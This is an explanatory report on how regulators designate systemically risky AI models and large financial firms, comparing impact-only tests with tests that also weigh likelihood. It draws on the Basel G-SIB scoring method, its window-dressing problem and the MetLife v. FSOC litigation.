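# Criteria for designating systemically risky AI models: impact indicators and likelihood assessment

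## What designation decides and how impact differs from likelihood

Designation is a legal decision, or an automatic rule, that places a firm or an AI model in a class with heavier duties. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began designating banks and insurers whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Lawmakers have since applied designation to AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that only providers of such models "with systemic risk" must meet the Act's substantial risk-management obligations.

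In finance, "systemic risk" usually describes the collapse of an entire financial system through connected failures, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues point out in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). The AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Both fields face the question of what a regulator must establish before designating a firm or model. Some tests require only an estimate of impact, which is how much harm would follow if the bad event happened. Others also require an estimate of likelihood, which is how probable the event is. The two kinds of test can select different firms and models, and regulators and courts have disagreed about which to use.

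### Sorting before any harm occurs

Regulators usually designate before harm occurs, because the duties that can follow are meant to prevent it. In October 2025 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, where it handles more than 90% of British searches. The CMA stressed that the designation was not a finding of wrongdoing and introduced no immediate requirements. It did allow the CMA to consider imposing requirements on Google.

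Punishment, unlike designation, requires a proven breach of a rule, and a small firm can break a rule as easily as a large one. The Central Bank of Ireland's *PRISM Explained* (2016) describes a supervisory system that kept the two separate. Officials sorted financial firms by the damage their failure could do, but they took enforcement action against badly behaved firms in every category, including the lowest.

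Designation also differs from product approval. When a medicines regulator refuses approval, the drug stays off the market. A designated model may already be on sale and normally remains so, with its developer under closer supervision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) rely on this difference in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They accept the computing power used to train a model as a first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but not as a condition for allowing a risky activity, because it tracks risk too loosely.

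The AI Act classifies "high-risk" systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or law enforcement. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the separate systemic-risk class depends on a model's underlying capabilities, considered before any specific deployment. A regulator may therefore have no record of use or accidents from which to calculate how often harm occurs.

### Impact, likelihood and expected loss

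The Irish central bank defined impact as the damage a firm could do to the financial system, the economy and citizens if it failed, and probability as the chance that it would fail, regardless of the damage. The same distinction applies to AI models, though the bad event might be a cyberattack that criminals carry out with the model's help rather than a bankruptcy. A likelihood also has to be stated for a specific period, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 1 in 100 over a decade.

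Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, expressed the distinction between impact and likelihood in notation that engineers still use. In their account, a risk analysis establishes what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the complete set of triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. They called the set without the probabilities, which contains only the pairs (s, x), the hazard. In these terms, a regulator who designates models on impact alone is assessing hazard.

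They also distinguished frequency, a measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a word people use for both. By probability they meant a degree of belief, which someone can state even for an event that has never happened. A likelihood assessment of a new AI model will often be a degree of belief, even when it is expressed as a number.

Expected loss joins the two quantities by multiplication: probability times impact. It is the average loss per period that would emerge over a very long run. Banks use it daily for loans, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the standard formula:

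EL = PD × LGD × EAD

- PD, the probability of default, is the average share of borrowers in a given rating grade who default within one year.
- LGD, loss given default, is the percentage of the exposure that the bank fails to recover, for instance after selling the collateral.
- EAD, exposure at default, is the amount outstanding when the borrower defaults, including money the borrower is likely to draw before then.

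If a borrower owes 1 million euros and belongs to a grade in which 2% default each year, and the bank would recover 60% of the money after a default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × 1,000,000, or 8,000 euros a year. The impact is the 400,000 euros the bank would lose in a default, and the likelihood is the 2% probability of default (PD). Supervisors sometimes use "loss given default" for the whole loss that follows a failure, which makes it another name for impact. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula to AI agents, using the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius" as the factors.

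Even banks plan for more than expected loss. They treat expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest rates and provisions. They hold capital for the years in which losses run far above the average. The Basel formula sets capital high enough that, under its model, losses have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding it in a year.

Expected loss can hide what a regulator wants to know about an AI model, such as how much harm it could do. Of two hypothetical models, model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10 billion euros of harm, and model B has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing 100 million euros of harm. Both have an expected loss of 10 million euros a year. A regulator that designates every model that could do more than 1 billion euros of harm would designate A but not B.

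If the yearly chances stay constant and the years are independent, model B has about a 65% chance of causing its harm at least once in a decade. Model A has about a 1% chance, but its harm would be a hundred times as large. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to treat such a pair as equal risks.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Model A's 1 in 1,000 chance is still ambiguous. It could describe the model as it comes out of training, or the model customers use, with trained refusals, usage monitoring and restricted access as safeguards. Kaplan and Garrick described risk, roughly, as hazard divided by safeguards. In their example, the ocean is the hazard, and someone crossing it in a rowboat runs a much greater risk than a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Adding safeguards can make the risk as small as desired, but never zero.

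Risk managers call the two quantities inherent risk and residual risk. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, defines inherent risk as the potential for harm before any controls are counted. Residual risk is what remains, for one specified configuration, after counting the controls supported by test evidence. Under these definitions, a strong control lowers the residual risk but doesn't change the inherent risk classification.

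Suppose A's yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 already accounts for its safeguards, and would be 1 in 50 without them. The expected loss is then 10 million euros a year with safeguards and 200 million without. An official who thinks the lower figure excludes safeguards, and reduces it further because the model refuses dangerous requests, counts the same safeguards twice. A likelihood assessment must therefore state whether it accounts for safeguards. An impact estimate may need to do the same, since some controls, such as a cap on how much money an AI agent can move, limit the size of the harm as well as its likelihood.

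A figure for risk after safeguards also applies only while those safeguards stay in place. The AI Act's recitals, which Uuk and colleagues quote, list "the potential to remove guardrails" and the way a developer releases a model among the factors that influence systemic risk. If A's developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), users could run it without the monitoring, and the 1 in 1,000 figure would no longer apply.

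Srivastava calculates how many tests without a failure are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below a given level. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 tests, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The calculation holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, so it fails when attackers try something new.

Under its *Supervisory Framework*, Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, for example, rates the risk to an institution's viability that remains after safeguards, on a scale from 1 to 8. A good rating may reflect strong controls or a low-risk business, and a reader can't tell which from the rating alone. OSFI also rates institutions by size, complexity and the effect their failure would have on the financial system, and uses the two ratings together to decide how intensively to supervise.

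### Stand-ins for impact

Regulators cannot observe the harm from an event that has not happened, so they use impact indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for impact. For AI models, the main ones are training compute, capability benchmarks and reach. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^25. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can do and compare it with others. Reach is the number of people or businesses that use the model.

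Koessler and colleagues rank such measures by how closely they track risk and how easy they are to obtain. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it early, but the researchers call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities track risk more closely and take more work to evaluate. But a capability score leaves out how many malicious actors want to use the model and how well society has prepared. Direct risk estimates would cover all of this, though in 2024 the researchers judged them still highly unreliable.

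The impact indicators also partly reflect likelihood. If a model has more users, a fault can hurt more people, and more people might misuse the model. Greater skill at hacking makes an attack more damaging and more likely to succeed. A regulator who relies only on the indicators therefore takes some account of likelihood, even without estimating it explicitly.

### Three designs for the test

In an impact-only designation, the regulator sets a cut-off on impact or its indicators and does not assess likelihood. International bank supervisors identify the world's most systemically important banks this way. Under this approach, model A is designated and model B is not, and A's developer cannot get the designation removed by showing that the harm has become less probable.

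Under a joint test, the regulator weighs impact and likelihood together before designating a model, and the result depends heavily on how it combines them. A cut-off of 5 million euros on expected loss would designate both models, while a cut-off of 20 million would designate neither. A regulator could also set separate minimums, such as 50 million euros of possible harm and a yearly chance of at least 1 in 50, which would designate only model B. Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, built a system on joint weighing in 2002 and has since replaced it. According to APRA (2018), its risk model had two dimensions, the probability and the impact of an entity's failure.

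In a two-stage design, the regulator designates models based on impact, then uses likelihood to set or adjust their duties. It designates Model A, whatever its likelihood, but not Model B. It may give Model A lighter duties if the model has good safeguards.

In the Irish system, officials combined several indicators into an impact score for each firm and used it to divide roughly 9,500 firms into four categories, "irrespective of the likelihood of failure". The category determined how much supervision a firm received. A firm in the top category had eight supervisors, while a medium-low firm got between a tenth and a fifth of one supervisor's time. A bank that bought a large book of business could move to a higher category automatically when it filed its next return. Staff could override the score to raise a firm's category but never to lower it. Once the categories were set, supervisors judged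 how likely the firms above the lowest category were to fail, gave written reasons, and pressed those firms to reduce the risks the supervisors had found.

The Irish and Australian systems determined how supervisors divided their attention among firms they already supervised, so their classifications had smaller consequences than a designation that creates new legal duties. The Irish central bank replaced its system with a newer approach in 2025. The law firm William Fry's *Central Bank updates supervisory approach* describes the change as a redesign that kept supervision risk-based.

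### Two kinds of error

Designating a harmless model, a false positive, burdens its developer with costs and delays that protect nobody. If a regulator instead misses a dangerous model, a false negative, it forgoes precautions that might have prevented harm. For any given test, lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases needless designations, so where to set it depends on which mistake seems worse. In supervising banks and insurers, OSFI says it accepts the risk of stepping in too early because it considers acting too slowly worse.

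Events are a poor guide to whether a regulator has made either mistake. Model A has about a 99% chance of not causing its harm over ten years, so ten years without that harm would be weak evidence that designating it was wrong.

Impact-only designation goes wrong when the indicator misstates the possible harm. Training compute, for example, overstates it for a model that used a great deal of compute but learned nothing dangerous, and understates it for a small specialised model that learned something dangerous. Impact-only designation also includes models whose possible harm is extremely unlikely. If A's true yearly chance were 1 in a million, A would still be in the class, even though its expected loss would be only 10,000 euros. A joint test could leave such a model out, but its result depends on the likelihood estimate. An official who puts A's chance at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1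 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of 1 million euros and wrongly exclude the model under a 5 million euro cut-off. In a two-stage design, the same error would leave A in the class but with duties that are too light.

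## Global banks ranked by the damage their failure would do

The list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, is the clearest case of impact-only designation. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 in response to the financial crisis, publishes the list each November using the Basel Committee's scoring method. Listed banks must hold extra capital so that they can absorb larger losses before failing. The latest list has 29 banks, the same number as the year before (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

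### Why the method leaves likelihood out

The Basel Committee sets out its method in *Global systemically important banks* (2021), chapter SCO40 of its rulebook. The version that took effect in November 2021 measures a bank's importance by the effect its failure could have on the global financial system and the wider economy. The Committee calls this a "loss-given-default (LGD) concept rather than a probability of default (PD) concept", meaning that it measures the impact of a failure rather than its likelihood.

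The chapter doesn't argue directly against using probability of default (PD), but its opening paragraphs explain the problem the Committee wanted to solve. A bank's owners don't bear the costs its failure would impose on others, so they may take risks that suit them but endanger the system. If investors expect a government to rescue the bank, they watch it less closely, and it can take still more risk, which makes distress more likely. On this account, a bank's importance is one cause of its riskiness, and a supervisor who waited for signs of distress would act late.

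The Basel Committee also prefers indicators because they are relatively simple and more robust than the available models. According to a footnote in its *Global systemically important banks* (2019), since superseded, models of each bank's contribution to systemic risk were at a very early stage and might miss some of what makes a bank systemically important.

That footnote concerns models of systemic risk in general, but estimates of PD for the largest banks have their own problems. Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021), in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, point out that there are no data on defaulted G-SIBs, because governments and merger partners stepped in. Market prices are a poor substitute because they can imply low risk just before a crisis. Goel and Mathur (2019), in *Playing it safe*, note that the price of insuring against a bank's default reached long-term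 lows in the run-up to the 2008 crisis.

There is a further reason to leave probability of default (PD) out of the ranking, though the Committee does not state it. The extra capital is meant to make failure less likely. If a low PD kept a bank off the list, a bank that became safer by holding the extra capital would come off the list and could then reduce its capital again.

### From balance sheet to score

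To represent the global banking sector, the Committee uses a sample of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, the previous year's G-SIBs, and any others that national supervisors add. It scores each banking group as a whole, including foreign subsidiaries, in five equally weighted categories.

| Category | Indicators and their weights | Why it adds to the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims across borders (10%), liabilities across borders (10%) | Authorities in several countries must coordinate the wind-up, and losses spread further |
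| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Other banks can't quickly take over the activity, and confidence suffers |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, securities outstanding (6.67% each) | Contracts carry distress to other institutions |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting of shares and bonds (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | Customers and markets lose services that few others provide |
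| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, hard-to-value "Level 3" assets, trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67% each) | Winding up the bank takes more time and money |

For each of the 13 indicators, the Committee divides a bank's amount by the total for the sample and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 basis points for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number. None of the indicators measures how much capital the bank holds, how profitable it is or how well its managers control risk.

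If a bank's category shares are 4%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 3%, its score is (400 + 300 + 300 + 400 + 300) ÷ 5, or 340 basis points. The cut-off for designation is 130, and the Committee sorts banks above it into "buckets" 100 points wide. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) lists the surcharge for each bucket and the banks in it.

| Bucket | Score | Capital surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
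|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 banks |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks |

The example bank falls into bucket 3, which carries a surcharge of 2% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. If the bank has 1 trillion euros of these assets, it must hold an extra 20 billion euros of its highest-quality capital. The top bucket is intentionally empty to discourage further growth. If a bank ever outgrew it, the Committee would add another with a higher surcharge.

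In 2013 the Committee capped one category, substitutability, at 500 points after finding that the category affected the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. On end-2018 data, Jiron and colleagues calculate that JPMorgan scored 437 with the cap and would have scored 565 without it, enough for bucket 5. A bank above the cap can take on more custody or payments business without raising its score, although its failure would then disrupt more customers.

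Each score is a share of the sample total, so the method ranks banks against each other. As Goel and Mathur observe, no score would change if all the banks in the sample doubled in size, even though the failure of any of them would do more damage to the economy.

### The limits on judgement

Supervisors can place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates (Basel Committee, *Global systemically important banks*, 2025). But chapter SCO40 allows this only in exceptional cases and requires documented, verifiable evidence. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it.

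Even then, the supervisor may consider only the impact of a failure. The Basel Committee expressly excludes the bank's riskiness, so a supervisor can't add a small, badly run bank to the list because it looks likely to fail, or remove a large one because it looks sound. The Committee also excludes views on how well a country could wind up a failing bank. Good wind-up arrangements would reduce the damage, so in this respect the score measures impact before safeguards. National supervisors may still set a higher surcharge for a G-SIB that lacks a credible wind-up plan.

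The definition of an indicator leaves more room for dispute than the override does. In May 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) agreed to consult on whether to add to the framework its treatment of cross-border exposures within the European banking union, the group of countries whose large banks share a supervisor. If lending between those countries counted as domestic, a French bank with a large Italian business would score lower even if its business stayed the same.

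### How likelihood sets the surcharge

Likelihood returns when the Committee decides how much extra capital to require. Its "expected impact" method compares each G-SIB with a reference bank, the most systemically important bank that is not a G-SIB. The surcharge should make the expected loss from the two banks equal:

PD(G-SIB) × LGD(G-SIB) = PD(reference) × LGD(reference)

A bank whose failure would do three times as much damage as the reference bank's must be a third as likely to fail, so that the expected damage is the same. The reference bank's failure is the benchmark for a loss that society will tolerate without an extraordinary rescue.

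In this equation, PD is a target that the extra capital should achieve, not a supervisor's assessment of the bank. Two banks in the same bucket have the same surcharge rate, even if one is much better run. A bank's riskiness affects the amount in euros only because the rate applies to risk-weighted assets.

The Committee never published a function linking capital to a bank's probability of default. Supervisors chose the surcharges by judgement, which left the function implicit. Jiron and colleagues of the US Federal Reserve set out to estimate it. They collected annual results from 1990 to 2018 for 351 banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and divided each bank's net income by its risk-weighted assets. They counted a bank as failing if it lost more than 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets in a year. A loss of that size would use up the standard buffer that all banks hold and push a bank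 with no other spare capital below its legal minimum.

Losses that large are rare. The researchers therefore used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the few worst observations to events that are rarer still. They fitted a curve to the worst 7.5% of results, 181 observations from 80 banks, and obtained:

PD(s) = 0.075 × (1.42 + 0.167s)^−3.57

Here s is the surcharge as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. With no surcharge, a bank has a 2.15% chance of failing each year. A surcharge of 1% reduces that to 1.45%. Each further half-point reduction takes more capital. Lowering the chance of failure from 1.5% to 1% requires raising the surcharge by 1.1 percentage points, and lowering it from 1% to 0.5% requires another 2.3. To be a third as likely to fail as the reference bank, a G-SIB would need an annual chance of failure of about 0.72%, for which the formula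 gives a surcharge of about 3.1%.

These figures describe large banks as a group and can't be used to predict which one will fail. They may also make G-SIBs look stronger than they are, because no G-SIB fails in the data and the largest banks' results in bad years reflect the government support they received.

### What a different calibration would change

Jiron and colleagues also replaced the supervisors' agreed cut-off. For each indicator, they used a clustering algorithm to separate banks with many similar competitors from banks that stand out, and took the largest bank in the first group as the reference. Combining the results gave a reference score of 152, which they rounded to 150. On end-2018 data, this higher cut-off would have removed UniCredit, Standard Chartered and Toronto-Dominion from the list.

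They lifted the cap on substitutability and replaced the buckets with a continuous curve, so that every increase in the score raises the surcharge a little. To do this, they tried two assumptions about how quickly damage grows with the score. The first fits the existing surcharges as closely as possible, and damage rises by about 15% for every 100 points. The second uses share prices to estimate how far the world stock market falls when a particular bank's shares do very badly, and damage rises by about 49% for every 100 points.

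| Bank, end-2018 data | Score with cap | Basel surcharge | Curve fitted to existing surcharges | Curve fitted to share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 437 | 2.5% | 2.58% | 5.81% |
| HSBC | 425 | 2.0% | 1.98% | 3.51% |
| Goldman Sachs | 236 | 1.5% | 1.23% | 0.98% |
| China Construction Bank | 224 | 1.0% | 1.18% | 0.84% |
| Toronto-Dominion | 131 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Goldman Sachs scored 12 points higher than China Construction Bank, which put Goldman in bucket 2 and China Construction Bank in bucket 1. Goldman's capital requirement was therefore half a percentage point higher under the Basel method, but it would have been only 0.05 percentage points higher on the first curve.

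The two results for JPMorgan use the same PD function and the same score, so the surcharge more than doubles entirely because of the different estimate of damage. Leaving likelihood out of the designation spares the Committee one uncertain estimate, but the estimate of impact is uncertain too. Jiron and colleagues accept that nobody knows the true relationship between score and damage, and that neither version is necessarily right.

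The share-price data broadly support the ranking, since banks with higher scores had larger estimated effects on the market. Part of that link arises because the calculation multiplies by the bank's own market value. The data showed no clear jump in damage between banks just below a score of 150 and those just above it, so where to draw the line remains a matter of judgement.

### Whether designated banks became less important

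The surcharge gives banks a reason to shrink, because capital is expensive. Goel and Mathur found that the average score of G-SIBs fell relative to that of other large banks in the years after the scheme began. Designated banks reduced their derivatives, their securities holdings and their share of borrowing within the financial system. But their share of cross-border activity rose, and some banks' total scores increased. Scores typically fell at the banks that had the highest scores in 2013 and faced the highest surcharges.

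Banks had other reasons to cut back after 2008, including weak profits and too much debt. To isolate the effect of the scheme, Goel and Mathur compared G-SIBs with other large banks over three periods (before the crisis, 2008 to 2011, and 2012 to 2017). G-SIBs were already growing more slowly than the others in the second period, and the gap widened once the scheme was in place. The researchers found no sign that G-SIBs had cut lending more than other banks. They call the results suggestive because central bank policies such as quantitative easing may have affected the two groups differently.

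American rules differ from European ones in their treatment of short-term wholesale funding, money that a bank borrows from professional investors who can withdraw it quickly. American regulators use the Basel score to designate a bank, then calculate a second score to set its surcharge, replacing substitutability with this type of funding. Goel and Mathur describe such funding as a driver of banks' probability of distress during the crisis, so something close to a likelihood indicator affects an American bank's surcharge but not its designation. American G-SIBs responded by reducing this funding after 2012 by roughly 7 percentage points more than European ones did.

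Goel and Mathur also estimated the probability that a bank would suffer distress within a year, defining distress as a halving of its share price or a downgrade below investment grade. For G-SIBs, this probability fell below its pre-crisis level and below that of other banks, mainly because of higher capital and more stable funding.

This evidence ends in 2018, and the decline in importance is harder to see after that. The number of banks in bucket 3 or above rose from three on end-2018 data to six on the 2026 list. BNP Paribas joined this group in November 2026, and its surcharge will rise from 1.5% to 2% in January 2028. The comparison is rough, because the Committee has added an indicator and included insurance subsidiaries in several others, and because scores are relative. Still, it does not support the idea that surcharges keep moving the largest banks down the ranking.

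A high rank also does not predict failure. Credit Suisse scored 196 on end-2018 data, behind 16 other banks, and had the lowest surcharge. In March 2023 UBS took it over in a rescue backed by the Swiss government. The 16 banks that ranked above it are all still on the list. The impact-only test had correctly placed Credit Suisse among the banks with heavier duties, but the bank's growing weakness would not have raised its surcharge under that test.

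### Shrinking in time for the year-end

Most of the indicators are year-end balance-sheet amounts, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking briefly in December, a practice supervisors call window dressing. The Committee publishes the cut-off, the bucket thresholds and the sample totals so that banks can see how their decisions affect their scores, but a bank can also use them to work out how much it needs to cut.

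The example bank scores 340, which is 11 points above bucket 2. It could cut positions on 31 December to lower its complexity share from 3% to 2.45%, then rebuild them in January. If everything else stayed the same, its score would fall to 329 and its surcharge would fall from 2% to 1.5%. On 1 trillion euros of risk-weighted assets, that would reduce its required capital by 5 billion euros.

Banks lower their scores by shrinking before the calculation date, a practice known as window dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee found sizeable year-end adjustments, particularly in derivatives. Its research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs. A Risk.net commentary, *Time for a (proper) G-Sib speeding ticket*, describes how large US banks grow and become more complex over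 the first three quarters, then shrink as the calculation date approaches. The practice weakens the evidence that designated banks became less important, and Goel and Mathur acknowledge that it may cause scores to understate the damage a failure would do.

According to Finadium, the Committee first consulted on replacing year-end values with averages over the reporting year. With an average of twelve month-end figures, the example bank's December cut would lower its score by only 1 point, to 339, and the bank would stay in bucket 3. On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing and a consultation on the wider method.

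Better measurement requires more data, and the Committee also has to decide how many banks should supply it. Under chapter SCO40, banks with total exposures above 200 billion euros must publish their indicators, whether or not they are designated. Raising the threshold to 350 billion euros could spare 24 banks from reporting, according to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*.

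## MetLife and the American dispute over likelihood of failure

The Basel Committee leaves likelihood of failure out of its ranking of banks. American regulators have repeatedly changed their position on whether to consider it for large financial firms that are not banks, such as insurers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress set up in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, decides which of these firms to designate. It left likelihood out when it designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, made assessing it a requirement in 2019, dropped the requirement in 2023 and proposed in March 2026 to restore it.

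The Treasury secretary chairs FSOC, which has ten voting members, among them the heads of the federal financial regulators. Designating a firm takes two-thirds of the votes, including the secretary's. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then supervises the firm, sets its capital and liquidity requirements, and makes it plan for its own winding-up.

### What "could pose a threat" leaves open

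Dodd-Frank gives FSOC two grounds for designating a firm. The first is that "material financial distress" at the firm "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The second is that the nature, size or connections of the firm's activities could pose the same threat, even if the firm is healthy.

The first ground involves both the chance that the firm gets into distress and the chance that its distress then damages the financial system. The word "could" refers to the damage, and Congress set no numerical threshold for its likelihood. Congress also didn't explicitly tell FSOC to estimate the chance of distress, and most of the argument since has been about whether FSOC must do so anyway.

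The Act also lists ten things FSOC must consider, such as a firm's debts and its ties to other large firms, and lets it add other "risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate. As the federal judge Rosemary Collyer recounts in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), FSOC issued guidance in April 2012 that sorted the ten into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) were for assessing the impact of a firm's distress on the economy, and Basel uses the same three names. FSOC wrote that the other three were for assessing how vulnerable the firm was to distress:

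- leverage, meaning how heavily the firm relies on borrowed money;
- liquidity risk and maturity mismatch, which arise when a firm owes money at short notice but holds assets it can't quickly sell;
- existing regulatory scrutiny, since a firm that nobody supervises closely may take more risk.

The guidance also recognized a threat to financial stability only if the disruption to finance would be severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy. FSOC named three routes by which the damage could spread. Under the exposure route, those who had lent to the firm or traded with it would lose money. Under the asset liquidation route, the firm would have to sell its holdings quickly, pushing down prices for other owners of similar assets. The third route was the loss of a service that other firms could not readily replace.

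### How FSOC designated MetLife

MetLife, a life insurance group with more than $900 billion in assets, learned in July 2013 that it was under review. It submitted over 21,000 pages of material, and FSOC staff met its representatives 12 times. In December 2014 FSOC voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife, relying only on the first ground and the first two routes.

FSOC assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, without estimating how likely that distress was. For example, holders of $30.6 billion in securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements could lose money. Customers could also cash in their policies, which would force MetLife to sell bonds and property into falling markets. FSOC thought state insurance regulators could not prevent this.

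MetLife disputed nearly every link in that chain. Its lawyers' *Brief for Appellee* (Sur, Scalia and colleagues, 2016) summarises the evidence it gave FSOC. No bank or insurer on the global lists of systemically important firms would have lost more than 2% of its equity if MetLife had become insolvent. The largest exposure of any such bank, after allowing for collateral and expected recoveries, was $3.2 billion. JPMorgan had recently paid $13 billion in a mortgage settlement without falling into distress. Policyholders who cashed in early would face penalties and taxes, and MetLife had a contractual right to delay many of the payments.

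Roy Woodall, who held the seat Congress had reserved for an insurance expert, cast the dissenting vote. He objected that FSOC's case depended on an insolvency "of unprecedented scale, of unexplained causation". His objection concerned both the likelihood of the event and its size. FSOC's guidance defined material financial distress as imminent danger of insolvency. MetLife's lawyers argued that FSOC had gone well beyond this definition by assuming, among other things, that all the group's insurance subsidiaries would fail at once.

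### Why the judge rescinded the designation

MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Collyer rescinded the designation on three grounds. But she accepted that MetLife was eligible for designation, rejecting its argument that its large foreign business put it outside the Act.

Collyer's first ground was that FSOC had changed its position on vulnerability without admitting it. The 2012 guidance described firms with high leverage, liquidity risk and little supervision as "more likely to be more vulnerable to financial distress". Collyer read this as a commitment to evaluate likelihood. Yet in the MetLife decision FSOC used all six categories to assess the effects of distress, and it denied that either the Act or the guidance called for a likelihood assessment. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so and gives good reasons. FSOC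 gave no reasons for a change because it maintained throughout the case that nothing had changed.

At the hearing, the Council's lawyer pointed to a sentence in the decision that called the threshold in MetLife's reading of the Act "unduly high and falsely precise". Collyer noted that the sentence seemed to concern the chance of damage to markets, not the chance that MetLife would fall into distress.

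The second ground was about impact. FSOC had added up what other firms stood to lose if they recovered nothing, without subtracting $48.7 billion for collateral. It argued that selling the collateral would push down prices, so collateral would reduce the danger from direct losses only by increasing the danger from asset sales. Collyer replied that FSOC had not quantified either effect or projected how large the losses would be and which institutions would suffer them, and that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". This criticism would also apply to an impact-only test, because a regulator who assumes distress still has to show how much harm would follow. Collyer added, however, that FSOC's reasoning would have fitted the Act's second ground for designation, under which size and connections can be enough by themselves.

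The third ground was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, because it thought Congress hadn't asked it to. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" could not ignore cost. Dodd-Frank also uses "appropriate" for the additional factors FSOC may consider, but limits them to "risk-related" ones. Collyer decided that cost could be risk-related, because billions of dollars in new expenses might make MetLife more likely to fail.

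The ruling therefore does not establish that impact-only designation is unlawful. On the first two grounds, the judge found that FSOC had broken promises made in its own guidance. She stated in a footnote that she did not deny FSOC's authority to interpret the Act, and she did not decide MetLife's further argument that the Act itself requires a likelihood assessment. The cost ground does rest on the Act, but it concerns the expense of designation, and even there she drew on the 2012 guidance to conclude that "risk" included the risk of distress.

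The government appealed, but the appeals court put the case on hold in August 2017 and dismissed it in January 2018. No higher court has ruled on Collyer's reasoning, and MetLife's designation stayed rescinded.

### The arguments on appeal

The appeal briefs discuss the principle in more depth than the ruling does. For the government, Mizer, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Brief for Appellant*, argued that Congress had told FSOC to assume distress and assess the consequences. They cited a neighbouring section of the Act, which refers to firms that may pose risks "in the event of" their distress or failure. They also denied that the six categories divide neatly into impact and vulnerability. High leverage, for example, makes a firm more fragile, but it also means the firm owes more to others and may have to sell more assets if it loses funding.

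Current and former members of Congress, including some sponsors of Dodd-Frank, supported FSOC. In *Brief Amici Curiae of Current and Former Members of Congress*, their lawyers, Wydra, Gorod and colleagues, pointed out that Congress wrote a likelihood test elsewhere in the Act, covering a company that "is, or is likely to be" unable to pay its debts, but did not use those words for designation.

Their main example was AIG, the insurer whose collapse in 2008 led to a government rescue of about $180 billion. Before the crisis, markets regarded the AIG unit at the centre of the trouble as an extremely safe trading partner because its parent had the top credit rating, AAA. A regulator who relied on that rating would have put AIG's likelihood of failure near zero. The example is a good reason to distrust market opinion as a measure of likelihood, but it is weaker evidence against the vulnerability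 factors in the 2012 guidance, which involve examining a firm's debts and supervision.

MetLife's side argued that a designation test that ignores the likelihood of distress has no limiting principle. Sur and colleagues wrote that Congress had not given FSOC "a roving mandate to designate every large financial company". If FSOC may assume that a firm is in distress and choose how severe the distress is, it can make almost any large firm look dangerous. FSOC had repeatedly written that MetLife's failure "could" cause losses, without saying whether that meant a 10%, 1% or 0.1% chance. The lawyers also thought it unreasonable to impose heavy costs on a firm with no plausible prospect of distress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in a separate brief, called a vulnerability analysis a precondition of designation.

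MetLife's lawyers also responded to the claim that nobody can predict a crisis. The Federal Reserve already tested banks against hypothetical recessions, specifying values for 28 variables such as unemployment and interest rates. They argued that FSOC could have tested MetLife in the same way.

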